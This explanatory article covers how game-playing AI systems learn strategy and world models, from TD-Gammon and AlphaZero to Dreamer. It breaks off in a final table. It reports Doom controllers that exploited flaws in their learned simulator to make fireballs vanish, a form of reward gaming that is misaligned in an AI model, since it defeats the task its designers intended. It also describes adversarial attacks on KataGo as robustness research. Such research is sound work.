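# Games as training grounds: how learning systems acquire strategy, world models and goals

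## What games, simulators and world models are

AI researchers have written programs to play games since the 1950s, starting with chess and draughts and later adding backgammon, Go, poker and video games. Many early programs followed procedures that people had designed for one game and that did not work for others. Most newer programs learn to play, starting out badly and improving as a training procedure adjusts their internal numbers over many games to make moves that tended to lead to good results more likely. This method is called reinforcement learning when the training signal is a score that the program earns by its own actions.

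A program that has learned to play a game well has acquired a strategy. It may also have acquired an internal way to predict what a move will lead to, and perhaps something that works like a goal. Researchers disagree about how learning systems acquire these things and how useful they are outside the game. These disagreements are easier to follow once a few terms are defined.

### Agents and environments

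An agent is whatever chooses the actions, and its environment is whatever it acts in, such as a board with an opponent, a video game or a warehouse floor. The agent repeatedly takes an action, and each time the environment changes and returns an observation and a reward, a number that measures how good the result was. The state is the full condition of the environment at a given moment, and an observation may show only part of it. Chess players see the whole state, but poker players can't see the cards in other people's hands.

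*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes this loop with probabilities. If the state at time *t* is *s*ₜ and the agent takes action *a*ₜ, the next state follows the distribution *p*(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), where the bar means "given". The observation *o*ₜ follows *p*(*o*ₜ | *s*ₜ). The agent tries to maximize the expected sum of its rewards.

Most writers treat the reward as part of the environment. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) limits the environment to the states, the actions and the rules for how states change, and assigns the reward to a separate task. The same maze can then be used for different tasks, such as finding the exit or patrolling the corridors. This separation is easy to miss in board games because the rulebook covers both how pieces move and what counts as winning.

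### A game with five stones

Five stones lie on a table. Two players, A and B, take turns, each removing one or two stones, and whoever takes the last stone wins. A moves first. A classroom worksheet, *Game Theory* (2015), uses the same game with any number of chips to teach the game tree, a diagram of every way in which play can go. For five stones the tree is small enough to print in full, with the player to move in brackets:

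```
5 (A)
├─ take 1 → 4 (B)
│   ├─ take 1 → 3 (A)
│   │   ├─ take 1 → 2 (B)
│   │   │   ├─ take 1 → 1 (A)
│   │   │   │   └─ take 1 → 0   A wins
│   │   │   └─ take 2 → 0       B wins
│   │   └─ take 2 → 1 (B)
│   │       └─ take 1 → 0       B wins
│   └─ take 2 → 2 (A)
│       ├─ take 1 → 1 (B)
│       │   └─ take 1 → 0       B wins
│       └─ take 2 → 0           A wins
└─ take 2 → 3 (B)
    ├─ take 1 → 2 (A)
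    │   ├─ take 1 → 1 (B)
    │   │   └─ take 1 → 0       B wins
    │   └─ take 2 → 0           A wins
    └─ take 2 → 1 (A)
        └─ take 1 → 0           A wins
```

There are eight complete games in the tree, and each player wins four, but A can always win by choosing the right moves. Ferguson's lecture notes, *Game Theory*, solve a similar game (21 chips, up to three per turn) by backward induction, which means starting from the end. The same method works here. With one or two stones left, the player to move takes them all and wins. With three left, the player to move loses, because the opponent can take whatever remains after that move. With four or five left, the player to move can win by taking one or two respectively, which leaves the opponent with three. A therefore opens by taking two, then wins by taking whatever B leaves.

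### What a policy, a value function, a simulator and a world model contain

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses an action in each situation. For this game it can be a list with one entry for each pile size: take two from a pile of five, one from four, two from two, one from one, and any allowed number from three. A bad rule, such as tossing a coin every turn, is also a policy.

A value function estimates the total future reward to expect from a situation. If the winner receives 1 and the loser 0, the value of a pile is the probability of winning from it. Write V(*n*) for the value, under best play, to the player who faces *n* stones. Then V(0) = 0, because the opponent has just taken the last stone, V(1) = 1, and for larger piles

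V(*n*) = the larger of 1 − V(*n* − 1) and 1 − V(*n* − 2).

The subtraction from 1 is there because the opponent faces the pile after each move, and one player's win is the other's loss. Values depend on how the players will go on to play. If both choose at random among the legal moves, an average takes the place of "the larger of", and the numbers come out differently:

| Stones left | Best move | Value under best play | Value under random play |
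|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | take 2 | 1 | 9/16 |
| 4 | take 1 | 1 | 5/8 |
| 3 | either | 0 | 1/4 |
| 2 | take 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | take 1 | 1 | 1 |

Lists and tables are enough for a game with five stones. Backgammon has roughly 10²⁰ positions, too many to list, so a learner has to rely on a neural network, which is a formula with many adjustable numbers. The network can give a usable estimate for positions that did not come up in training.

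A simulator is a program that returns the exact next state for any state and action. For this game, it needs only one line, which subtracts the number taken from the number left, passes the turn, and stops at zero. It doesn't specify which moves are good or that three is a bad pile to face. An agent works this out by running the simulator forward along different moves and comparing the results. According to *AI and Wargaming* (2020), a simulator used this way should be easy to copy and quick to run, since a planner tries one continuation, goes back, and tries another. Gym, a widely used collection of training environments that includes Atari games, had only limited support for planning when that paper appeared.

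A world model is a learned predictor of how an environment changes in response to actions. For example, a network that is given no rules can learn to predict the pile after each move from enough records of play, such as "five stones, take two, three stones left". It then contains roughly the same information as the simulator, but its predictions can be wrong, especially for situations that are rare in the records. If nobody in the records ever took two stones from a pile of two, its prediction for that case is a guess.

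The records have to include the moves. Zhu points out that a predictor that isn't given the actions averages over the behaviour in its data. If it is trained on players who nearly always take two from a pile of five, it will predict a pile of three next. That prediction is accurate for those players, but it doesn't show what would happen if a player took one.

A world model is explicit if engineers build it as a separate part of the system, and implicit if it is encoded in a network trained for something else, such as choosing moves. Zhu finds the term "surprisingly ambiguous", noting that writers apply it to both video generators and learned simulators, and that even a policy can count as containing a model of the world. The five-stone game is a reason for caution about that last point, because an agent can play it perfectly by following the list of moves above, which contains no predictions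 about the pile. Large games have too many positions for such a list, so playing them well depends more on some internal model, but good play alone does not prove that a network has one.

A simulator or world model of the pile does not depend on who counts as the winner. Suppose that whoever takes the last stone now loses, a variant that Ferguson calls misère play. Moves still subtract stones in the same way, but the lost positions become one and four stones, and A's best opening changes from taking two to taking one. An agent with a flawless model that kept its old policy would take two and leave B in a winning position.

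Model-free learning doesn't use a separate predictor of outcomes. A simple model-free learner keeps a number for each pair of pile and move, starting at 0.5. After each game, it shifts the numbers for the moves it made a tenth of the way towards 1 if it won, or towards 0 if it lost, so a single win that began with taking two raises that move's number to 0.55. If the learner keeps trying both openings against a competent opponent, the number for "five stones, take two" ends up well above the one for "five stones, take one", even though the learner never calculates that taking two from five leaves three.

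Model-based learning uses a separate model, supplied in advance or learned, to predict outcomes before the agent acts or to generate extra practice. With an exact simulator, an agent could find A's winning opening without playing any games. The model-free learner needs far more practice, but it avoids the mistakes that a faulty model can cause.

### What the choice of a game settles

The choice of training game determines what kind of problem the agent faces. Zhu sorts these problems by whether the agent knows the rules by which the state changes and whether it can observe the state. In chess, the agent can know the rules and see the whole board, so the remaining difficulty is planning. If the state is partly hidden, the agent must also estimate it from what it has seen so far. If the rules are unknown, the agent has to learn from experience how the environment behaves, or at least which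 actions lead to reward.

*OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a software library of games for research, defines hidden information in terms of histories. A history is the sequence of actions since the start of play, and histories that the player to move cannot tell apart are grouped together. A game has perfect information if every group contains only one history, and imperfect information otherwise. If A made the first move under a cloth, B would have to choose one move for two possible histories, one with four stones left and one with three. Simultaneous moves can be treated the same way. Rock, paper, scissors is equivalent to a game in which one player writes down a choice, lays it face down, and waits for the other to choose.

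Lanctot and colleagues represent chance as an extra player with a fixed random policy, so a dice roll in backgammon is a move by this player. A planner must then weigh the possible results of each action by their probabilities. In a game with two ordinary players and one winner, whatever helps one side hurts the other, so an agent can safely prepare for the reply that is worst for it. It can't assume this opposition when there are more players or when their interests partly overlap.

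Luo and colleagues distinguish dense rewards, which come frequently during a game, from sparse ones, such as a win or loss at the end of a long game. Sparse rewards make it hard to tell which of many actions deserve credit. This problem is severe in a game with thousands of actions but hardly arises in the five-stone game, which ends within five moves. Points along the way can help, but they can also conflict with the final aim. If each stone earned a point immediately, a player facing four stones would gain more at first by taking two than by taking one, but would then lose the game.

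The table compares six games that recur in this research, and the lengths it gives are approximate. The Atari games are console games, mostly from the late 1970s and the 1980s, such as Breakout, in which the player knocks down a wall with a ball. In StarCraft, players build and command armies in real time. Minecraft is an open-ended game of gathering, building and survival.

| Game | Rules | Can players see the whole state? | Chance | Players | Length | Score |
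|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Short and written down | Yes | None | 2 | Tens of moves each | At the end |
| Go | Short and written down | Yes | None | 2 | Often over 200 moves in all | At the end |
| Poker | Short and written down | No, opponents' cards are out of sight | The deal | 2 to about 10 | A few decisions per hand, over many hands | Chips after each hand |
| An Atari game (Breakout) | Inside the game program | Mostly; one still image does not show motion | Little or none, unless researchers add it | Usually 1 | Minutes, or thousands of screen images | Points along the way |
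| StarCraft | Inside the game program | No, only areas near a player's own forces | Little | Usually 2 in research | Often 10 to 20 minutes, with thousands of actions | At the end |
| Minecraft | Inside the game program | No, only the surroundings | Random terrain and events | 1 or more | No fixed end | No overall score; researchers set tasks |

The experimenter partly decides whether the rules count as "known". An Atari game runs on exact rules, and software that imitates the console can save and restore the game's state, so it can serve as a simulator. Researchers often withhold this simulator and give the agent only the screen and the score. A chess program can also start without the rules and learn from play what its moves do.

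### Why researchers chose games

A computer can run many copies of a game at once, day and night, and a lost game uses only computing time. A robot, by contrast, wears out, works at the speed of the physical world and can break things while it explores. Zhu adds that many real situations do not allow a return to identical starting conditions. In a game program, an experimenter can set the pile back to three stones as often as needed, try each move from exactly the same position, and so attribute a difference in outcome to the move.

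A game's score is also beyond dispute, as is checkmate in chess. Scoring a robot is harder. Zhu notes that its reward might combine success, speed, energy use and safety. Somebody has to decide how to weigh these, so two laboratories may disagree about whether a household robot did a good job. Popular games also have human players of known strength, whose ratings and championships provide a scale for a machine's skill. And once many groups work on the same games, they can compare methods directly. Lanctot and colleagues hoped that their library would do for research on multiplayer games what a shared collection of Atari games had done for research on single agents.

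### Four views

Researchers have drawn different lessons from this work. Some think an agent should plan with an exact simulator, as AlphaZero did when it was given the rules of chess and Go and learned by playing against itself. Others think an agent should learn its own simulator from experience, as MuZero did, because most environments outside games don't come with one. A third group thinks nobody needs to build a world model, since one can form inside a large network trained for some other purpose. Sceptics answer that the clean rules and easy practice that make games convenient also make them a misleading guide to general ability. These groups disagree about how far an agent can trust a simulated outcome, and how the choice of games, levels and game records shapes what a system learns. They also disagree about whether skill in one game carries over to anything else, and whether a score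 can represent what people value in the real world.

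## Learning strategy by self-play with an exact simulator

Backgammon, chess and Go have complete written rules, so a program can simulate any line of play without error. It can also practise by self-play, playing against current or earlier copies of itself, for as long as its computers run. Researchers who favour planning with an exact simulator argue that this is enough for a program to discover strategy, without human games to imitate or human advice about which positions are good. The evidence for this view begins in the early 1990s with a backgammon program that did almost no searching.

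### Temporal-difference learning

The model-free learner described earlier adjusted its numbers only at the end of a game, when it knew who had won. Temporal-difference learning adjusts them after every move, by comparing each prediction with the one that follows it:

V(*s*) ← V(*s*) + α[*r* + γV(*s*′) − V(*s*)]

Here *s* is the current situation, *s*′ is the next one, and *r* is the reward received between them. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The bracketed term is the difference between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one, and the learning rate α sets how far the learner moves the old estimate toward the new one.

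Suppose player A learns the five-stone game this way and keeps estimates only for the piles that A faces. Every estimate starts at 0.5, with α = 0.1 and γ = 1. In the first game A takes two stones from five, B takes one from three, and A faces two. No reward has arrived and both estimates are 0.5, so V(5) stays where it is. A then takes the last two stones and wins. The reward is 1 and nothing follows the end of the game, so the update is

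V(2) ← 0.5 + 0.1[1 + 0 − 0.5] = 0.55.

If the second game goes the same way, the step from five stones to two now has an effect:

V(5) ← 0.5 + 0.1[0 + 0.55 − 0.5] = 0.505.

The win has begun to raise the estimate for a position two of A's moves before the end. Over many games, the results spread back from final positions to earlier ones. This is much like backward induction, except that the learner only updates positions that come up in play.

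### TD-Gammon

Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, combined this method with a neural network to play backgammon, a race in which players move their pieces (checkers) by dice rolls and can send an exposed enemy checker back to the start. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, gives the rule for changing the network's weights *w*, its adjustable numbers:

*w*ₜ₊₁ − *w*ₜ = α(*Y*ₜ₊₁ − *Y*ₜ) Σₖ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇*Y*ₖ, summed over *k* = 1 to *t*

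*Y*ₜ is the network's prediction of the result at step *t*, and the gradient ∇*Y*ₖ gives the direction to move each weight to raise the prediction at step *k*. The parameter λ controls how far back a correction reaches. At λ = 0 the rule corrects only the latest prediction, and at λ = 1 it corrects all predictions so far equally. After the last move, the actual result replaces *Y*ₜ₊₁.

The network scored the position that each legal move would lead to, and the program played the highest-scoring move for both sides. The weights started out random, so the early play was random too, and games could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in games between people. Within a few thousand games, the network had learned to hit exposed checkers and to avoid exposing its own. After 200,000 games, a network given only the positions of the checkers played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's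 earlier program, which had learned from expert games and used features he had designed by hand.

The versions that challenged champions used some human knowledge, because Tesauro added Neurogammon's features to their input. In 1991 TD-Gammon lost 13 points over 51 games against three leading players. Version 2.1 later lost a 40-game session against Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point. According to the encyclopedia article *TD-Gammon*, that version trained on 1.5 million games.

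TD-Gammon also changed how people play. For about 30 years nearly all experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting", which leaves a checker exposed in the hope of building a strong position around it. TD-Gammon rated "splitting" the two checkers furthest from home higher. In 1992 Robertie published an analysis that supported this choice with rollouts, in which the program played out each candidate position to the end many times with different dice. Because TD-Gammon itself played the rollouts, they were not an independent test, but some top players then tried splitting and won tournaments with it. By 1995, according to Tesauro, slotting had almost disappeared from competition.

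Tesauro credited part of this success to the dice. Random rolls pushed the program into positions it would not have chosen and ensured that even senseless games ended. In a game without chance, he warned, a program could settle into a narrow set of positions and learn a terrible strategy that works well enough against itself. Other researchers had seen such failures in draughts and Go, and he expected self-play in these games to need artificial randomness.

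Tesauro also warned about applications outside games, such as controlling robots or trading shares. A backgammon program picks its next position from a list of legal moves, so it never has to learn a world model, which he called a "forward model". But a robot's controller has to learn how motor commands produce movement, and a trading program has only a fixed set of past prices to learn from. He therefore advised starting with problems that a computer can simulate almost completely.

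### How AlphaZero chooses a move

Dice and many legal moves give backgammon several hundred possible continuations per turn, so TD-Gammon relied on its learned evaluation of positions and looked at most a couple of moves ahead. Chess programs instead examined millions of positions per second and scored them with formulas that experts had tuned. DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, combined learned evaluation with search in AlphaGo, which started from records of human games and beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned without human games, and AlphaZero extended its method to chess and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess.

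*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which uses a single network with two outputs. Given a position, the network returns a probability for each move, as a first guess at which moves are worth playing, and a value *v* between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). AlphaZero then improves on the first guess using tree search, which runs the simulator forward along different moves.

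Each simulation starts at the current position and follows the moves already in the tree until it reaches a position that is new to it. The rules of the game supply every position along the way exactly. The network evaluates the new position, and the program adds this value to the running averages of the moves that led there, reversing the sign at each turn because the players' interests are opposed. When it has to choose between moves inside the tree, it takes the one with the highest

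Q + *c* · P · √(total visits) / (1 + visits).

Q is the average value of the simulations that went through the move, P is the network's probability for the move, and "visits" is the number of those simulations. "Total visits" is the number of simulations across all the moves, and the constant *c* sets the weight of exploration. The second term is large for moves with a high P and few visits, and it shrinks as their visits accumulate.

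Take *c* = 1 and two moves. A has P = 0.6, Q = 0.1 and 8 visits, and B has P = 0.4, Q = 0.2 and 1 visit. There are 9 visits in total, and the square root of 9 is 3:

A: 0.1 + 0.6 × 3/9 = 0.3
B: 0.2 + 0.4 × 3/2 = 0.8

The program searches B. If the new position has a value of −0.6 for the player choosing the move, B's average drops from 0.2 to −0.2. With ten visits in total, A now scores about 0.31 and B about 0.22, so the next simulation goes to A. The network's guess can lead the program to try a move, but the program keeps searching that move only if the simulations go well.

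### How the search trains the network

When the search ends, the share of visits that each move received forms a new set of probabilities, π. These are usually better than the network's first guess, since they take into account what happens several moves later. During training AlphaZero draws its move from π, finishes the game and records the result *z* as −1, 0 or +1. It then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

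*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ πₐ log *p*ₐ + *k*‖θ‖²,

where the sum runs over the legal moves *a*, *p*ₐ is the network's probability for move *a*, and *k* is a small constant.

The squared term pulls the predicted value towards the result. If the network gave a position 0.2 and the player won, this term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The middle term pulls the network's probabilities towards those of the search. Suppose the network gave moves A and B probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, but the search spent 30% of its visits on A and 70% on B. With natural logarithms, the term is about 0.79, and it would fall to its minimum of about 0.61 if the network matched the search. The last term discourages very large weights, which helps keep the network from fitting accidents of its training games.

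Training therefore lets the network make a sensible first guess about positions that once took many simulations to understand, so the next search can start from that guess and look further. The network needs no human examples because it learns from the better moves found by the search and from the game's result, which the rules determine. AlphaZero also adds random noise to the network's first guesses so that it keeps trying unlikely moves. This noise has roughly the effect in chess and Go that Tesauro thought the dice had in backgammon.

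### Results in Go, chess and shogi

After three days of training from random play, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues then trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each of three games and matched it against a leading program, with one minute per move:

| Game | AlphaZero's training time before it overtook an earlier program | Opponent in the final 100 games | Won | Drawn | Lost |
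|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 4 hours (Stockfish) | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Under 2 hours (Elmo) | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 8 hours (the AlphaGo that beat Lee) | AlphaGo Zero, trained for 3 days | 60 | 0 | 40 |

AlphaZero's short training time is misleading because DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate the practice games. Four hours of training would have taken one chip more than two years. The hardware also differed in the final matches, where AlphaZero ran on four such chips and Stockfish on 64 processor threads.

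In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second against Stockfish's 70 million, so its advantage lay in choosing which positions to examine. During self-play it discovered the twelve openings that people play most often, although it had never seen a human game. DeepMind used the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, apart from scaling the exploration noise to the number of legal moves, but trained a separate network for each game. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for shogi can't play Go well.

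### Why self-play can teach, and why it can go in circles

A beginner that plays only against a champion loses every game, so it gets the same signal whatever it does. In self-play the opponent is always about as strong as the learner, so wins and losses depend on the quality of the moves. The opponent improves along with the learner, so practice gets harder without anyone having to design a series of lessons. In AlphaGo Zero, a new version of the network started generating practice games only once it had won 55% of its games against the best earlier version. AlphaZero dropped this test and always played with its latest network.

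However, a learner can beat its previous version without improving overall. In rock, paper, scissors, a learner trained against a copy that always plays rock will switch to paper. Trained against a copy that always plays paper, it will switch to scissors, and then back to rock. Each version always beats the one before it, but after three rounds the learner is back where it began. The only strategy that no opponent can exploit is to choose at random, playing each option a third of the time, and a learner that always adapts to beat its latest opponent never settles on this strategy.

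In StarCraft II, a strategy that beats one opponent often loses to another. An early attack, for example, can beat a player who invests in the economy but lose to one who invests in defence. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its StarCraft program, against a population of opponents instead of a single one. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019) calls this population a league of strategies and counter-strategies. The main agents trained against the whole league, including frozen copies of past players, so a strategy that beat the newest opponent but lost to an older one would face the older one again. Other agents, called exploiters, trained only to find weaknesses that the main agents then had to fix. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level with all three of the game's factions and ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players.

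AlphaStar is weaker evidence than AlphaZero that rules, search and self-play are enough. It did not use tree search, which is much harder when players see only part of the map. According to DeepMind (2019), its league also began with agents trained by supervised learning to imitate human players.

### The attacks on KataGo

Researchers had argued that strong players of real games rarely form such circles, so if A beats B and B beats C, then A nearly always beats C. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this in Go on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play as AlphaZero does. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat one frozen copy of KataGo. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained adversary would have lost every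 game, so the researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it up to stronger ones.

The researchers' first adversary made KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. A simple rule against early passing stopped it completely. The researchers repeated the attack against the repaired program and found a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new adversary led KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

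The ring attack won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than any human. The attack still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits per move, which take over an hour on a good home computer. Yet the adversary is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs. Since it beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, the wins form a cycle like the one in rock, paper, scissors, even at the highest level of play.

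People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically anyone.

KataGo's simulator of the rules was exact, so the fault lay in how KataGo evaluated positions. The search rule sends most simulations to moves that the network already rates highly. If the network evaluates a ring as safe, the search spends few simulations on the moves that would save it. More search lowered the attacker's win rate, but it required more computation than most users could run.

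KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but with further training it found variations that worked. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two defences of their own. The first was nine rounds of training in which an adversary searched for new attacks and KataGo trained against them. The second replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness arose because the old network processes the board in small patches.

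| Version attacked | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the attacker | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 network, no defence | Ring | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| 2022 network, no defence | Ring | 10,000,000 | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| December 2023, more such training | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
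| December 2023, more such training | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | Tseng and colleagues |
| May 2024, with the newer attacks added | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Vision transformer | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The defences made attacks harder, and each defended program dealt well with the attacks it had trained on. None of the defences generalized to new variations, although people find all the rings about equally easy to handle.

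In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then cannot recapture because the superko rule forbids recreating an earlier board position. A commenter on the forum version of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the study, examined the network's raw outputs and concluded that it had not learned that this rule matters, since the rule hardly ever affects the right move in ordinary games. A network can learn almost nothing about a rule that its simulator applies perfectly if the rule rarely affects the best move in training.

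Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. An opponent with the same blind spot never exploits a misjudged ring of stones, so nothing in the training games corrects the mistake. They can't rule out a broader weakness of neural networks, because every superhuman Go program that fell to the attack uses neural networks and was trained by self-play. Both teams suggest training against a varied population, as AlphaStar did, or using methods that aim directly at a strategy no opponent can exploit. Either could preserve the case for exact simulators while giving up the idea that a program learns best by playing against a copy of itself.

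Similar fragility appears in much smaller games. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested self-play agents on simplified poker and other games against an adversary that could remove some of their legal actions. Removals chosen by the adversary hurt the agents 2.2 times as much as random removals in a poker game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in one with 5,531. Longer training did not help the agents recover. This test is harsher than KataGo's, though, because the adversary changes the rules the agents had learned, while KataGo lost to legal moves.

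In ordinary play KataGo is still stronger than people, but by less than many had assumed. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat it 2–1 in a match where he started each game with a two-stone advantage, worth about 18 points. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that some analysts had thought a human might need six stones. KataGo had 20 seconds per move, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*, so its search fell far short of the ten million visits in Wang's experiment. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* quotes Shin as saying before the match that people "simply cannot beat AI in an even game".

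The commentator Park Jung-sang, himself a professional, thought that without ten years of human training with Go programs, winning even with a three-stone handicap would have been difficult. Shin saw a weakness in KataGo's style: "Even when it is behind, it doesn't take desperate risks." Self-play may be part of the reason, since a copy of KataGo would seldom fall for a bluff, and practice against it would give little reward for bluffing.

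## Learning a simulator from experience

AlphaZero and KataGo plan with a program that applies the rules of Go exactly. No one has written exact rules for how a towel moves in a robot's gripper. For environments like that, some researchers want the agent to learn its own simulator from experience.

The best argument for learning a simulator is that real experience is scarce. A half-trained robot can break things in the real world, but it can fail safely any number of times inside a model. Training a model also extracts more from each recording, because every frame gives the network something to predict, while a reward may arrive only once in thousands of frames. An agent can also reuse the model when its goal changes, because the model describes how the world changes, which does not depend on the goal.

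Zhu separates planning with such a model from practising in it, which improves a policy that can then act without looking ahead.

### Practising inside a learned version of Doom

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed training a controller together with a learned model in 1990. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, made the idea work on screen images. One of their tests used the shooting game Doom. The player stands in a room while monsters on the far side throw fireballs, and has to stay alive for up to 2,100 time steps, about a minute. They trained the agent in five steps:

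1. An agent moved at random through 10,000 games while the researchers recorded its actions and the screen.
2. A vision network learned to compress each image into a code of 64 numbers, from which it could roughly redraw the image.
3. A memory network learned to predict the next code and whether the player would die. It estimates P(*z*ₜ₊₁, *d*ₜ₊₁ | *a*ₜ, *z*ₜ, *h*ₜ), where *z* is the code, *d* marks death, *a* is the action and *h* is the network's running summary of the past.
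4. A controller with only 1,088 adjustable numbers learned to choose actions from *z* and *h*. It practised entirely inside the memory network's predictions, and an evolutionary algorithm selected the versions that survived longest.
5. The researchers put the controller into the real game.

The best controller survived 1,092 steps on average in real Doom. The task counts as solved at 750, and the best entry on the public leaderboard had reached 820. The memory network could not keep track of the number of monsters, so a controller can learn a useful skill from a model that gets visible facts wrong.

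The first controllers had instead learned to move in ways that kept the predicted monsters from firing or made a fireball vanish as it formed. *AI Finds A Way*, a 2026 account of the experiment, calls this playing the model instead of the game. The controller could read the memory network's internal summary, which made the model's flaws easier to find. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this access to letting a player see a game engine's memory.

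To fix this, they raised a setting called the temperature, which made the predictions more random. A trick that depends on one exact prediction then stops working reliably.

| Temperature | Average steps survived in the model | Average steps survived in real Doom |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that moves at random survives about 210 steps in the real game. At the lowest temperature, the monsters in the model never fired, so the controller earned nearly perfect scores there but did worse than the random agent in the real game. Too high a temperature also hurt, because the added randomness made the model too hard to learn in. The controllers that did worst in the real game scored highest inside the model, so the researchers could pick the right temperature only by testing in the real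 game.

Random play was enough to collect the training records because fireballs fly at players of any skill, but in most games a beginner never sees the later parts. Ha and Schmidhuber therefore suggested repeating a cycle in which the agent plays the real game, updates its model, improves its policy inside the model, and then plays again with the better policy.

### Dreamer

The Dreamer agents, developed by Danijar Hafner and others, run this cycle continuously. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe the third version, DreamerV3. Its world model trains the vision and memory parts together:

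*h*ₜ = *f*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *z*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁)  (update the summary of the past)
*ẑ*ₜ ~ *p*(*ẑ*ₜ | *h*ₜ)  (predict the next code without seeing the image)
*z*ₜ ~ *q*(*z*ₜ | *h*ₜ, *x*ₜ)  (form the code from the image *x*ₜ)

Training brings the outputs of the second and third lines closer together, so the model learns to predict an image's code without seeing the image. Giving every image the same code would make this prediction trivial, but training prevents that by also requiring the model to reconstruct the image from its code, and by no longer tightening the match once it is close enough. The model also predicts the reward and whether the game continues.

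To practise, Dreamer starts from a situation in its stored experience and uses its world model to predict what follows for 16 steps. At each step, a second network, the actor, chooses an action, and the world model predicts the next code and reward. Dreamer doesn't need to generate images, which saves computation. A third network, the critic, is a value function that estimates the rewards beyond the sixteenth step. This estimate matters a great deal because, at Dreamer's discount factor of 0.997, a reward 1,000 steps away still keeps about 5% of its weight. In the real game, the actor chooses actions without search.

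Earlier agents needed new settings for each kind of task, partly because rewards differ so much in size. DreamerV3 predicts a compressed version of large numbers,

symlog(*x*) = sign(*x*) ln(|*x*| + 1),

which turns a reward of 1 into 0.69 and a reward of 1,000 into 6.9. With this and similar devices, the same settings beat specialised methods across more than 150 tasks, although each task still needed its own training.

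Minecraft was the hardest game DreamerV3 was tested on. To get a diamond, a player must gather wood, make tools, mine stone and then iron, and craft an iron pickaxe before digging for diamonds underground. DreamerV3 was the first agent to get one without recordings of human play or a planned series of lessons, and it did so within 100 million steps.

Dreamer 4 attempted the same task without playing the game at all during training. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, gave it 2,541 hours of recordings of hired players, with their mouse movements and key presses. Its world model learns to restore damaged frames. Training mixes a frame's clean code *z*₁ with random noise *z*₀,

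*z̃* = (1 − τ)*z*₀ + τ*z*₁,

where τ = 0 is pure noise and τ = 1 is the clean code. The network sees the earlier frames, the actions and *z̃*, and has to recover *z*₁. It generates a new frame by starting from noise and cleaning it up in four passes, compared with 64 or more in typical models of this kind. This makes it fast enough for a person to play inside it on one graphics processor. Dreamer 4 also adds slight noise to the frames it has already generated, which makes it less sensitive to its own small mistakes.

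Next, Dreamer 4 learns to imitate the recorded players and to predict rewards. Finally, it improves its policy by reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts, with a penalty for straying too far from the imitated behaviour. The penalty keeps practice near situations the world model has seen, so its purpose is similar to that of the randomness in Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom experiment. The researchers also kept the world model's training data broad, because a model trained mainly on recordings of success would tend to predict success whatever the agent did.

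| System | What it learned from | Played Minecraft during training? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Its own play, up to 100 million steps | Yes | Reliably discovered diamonds |
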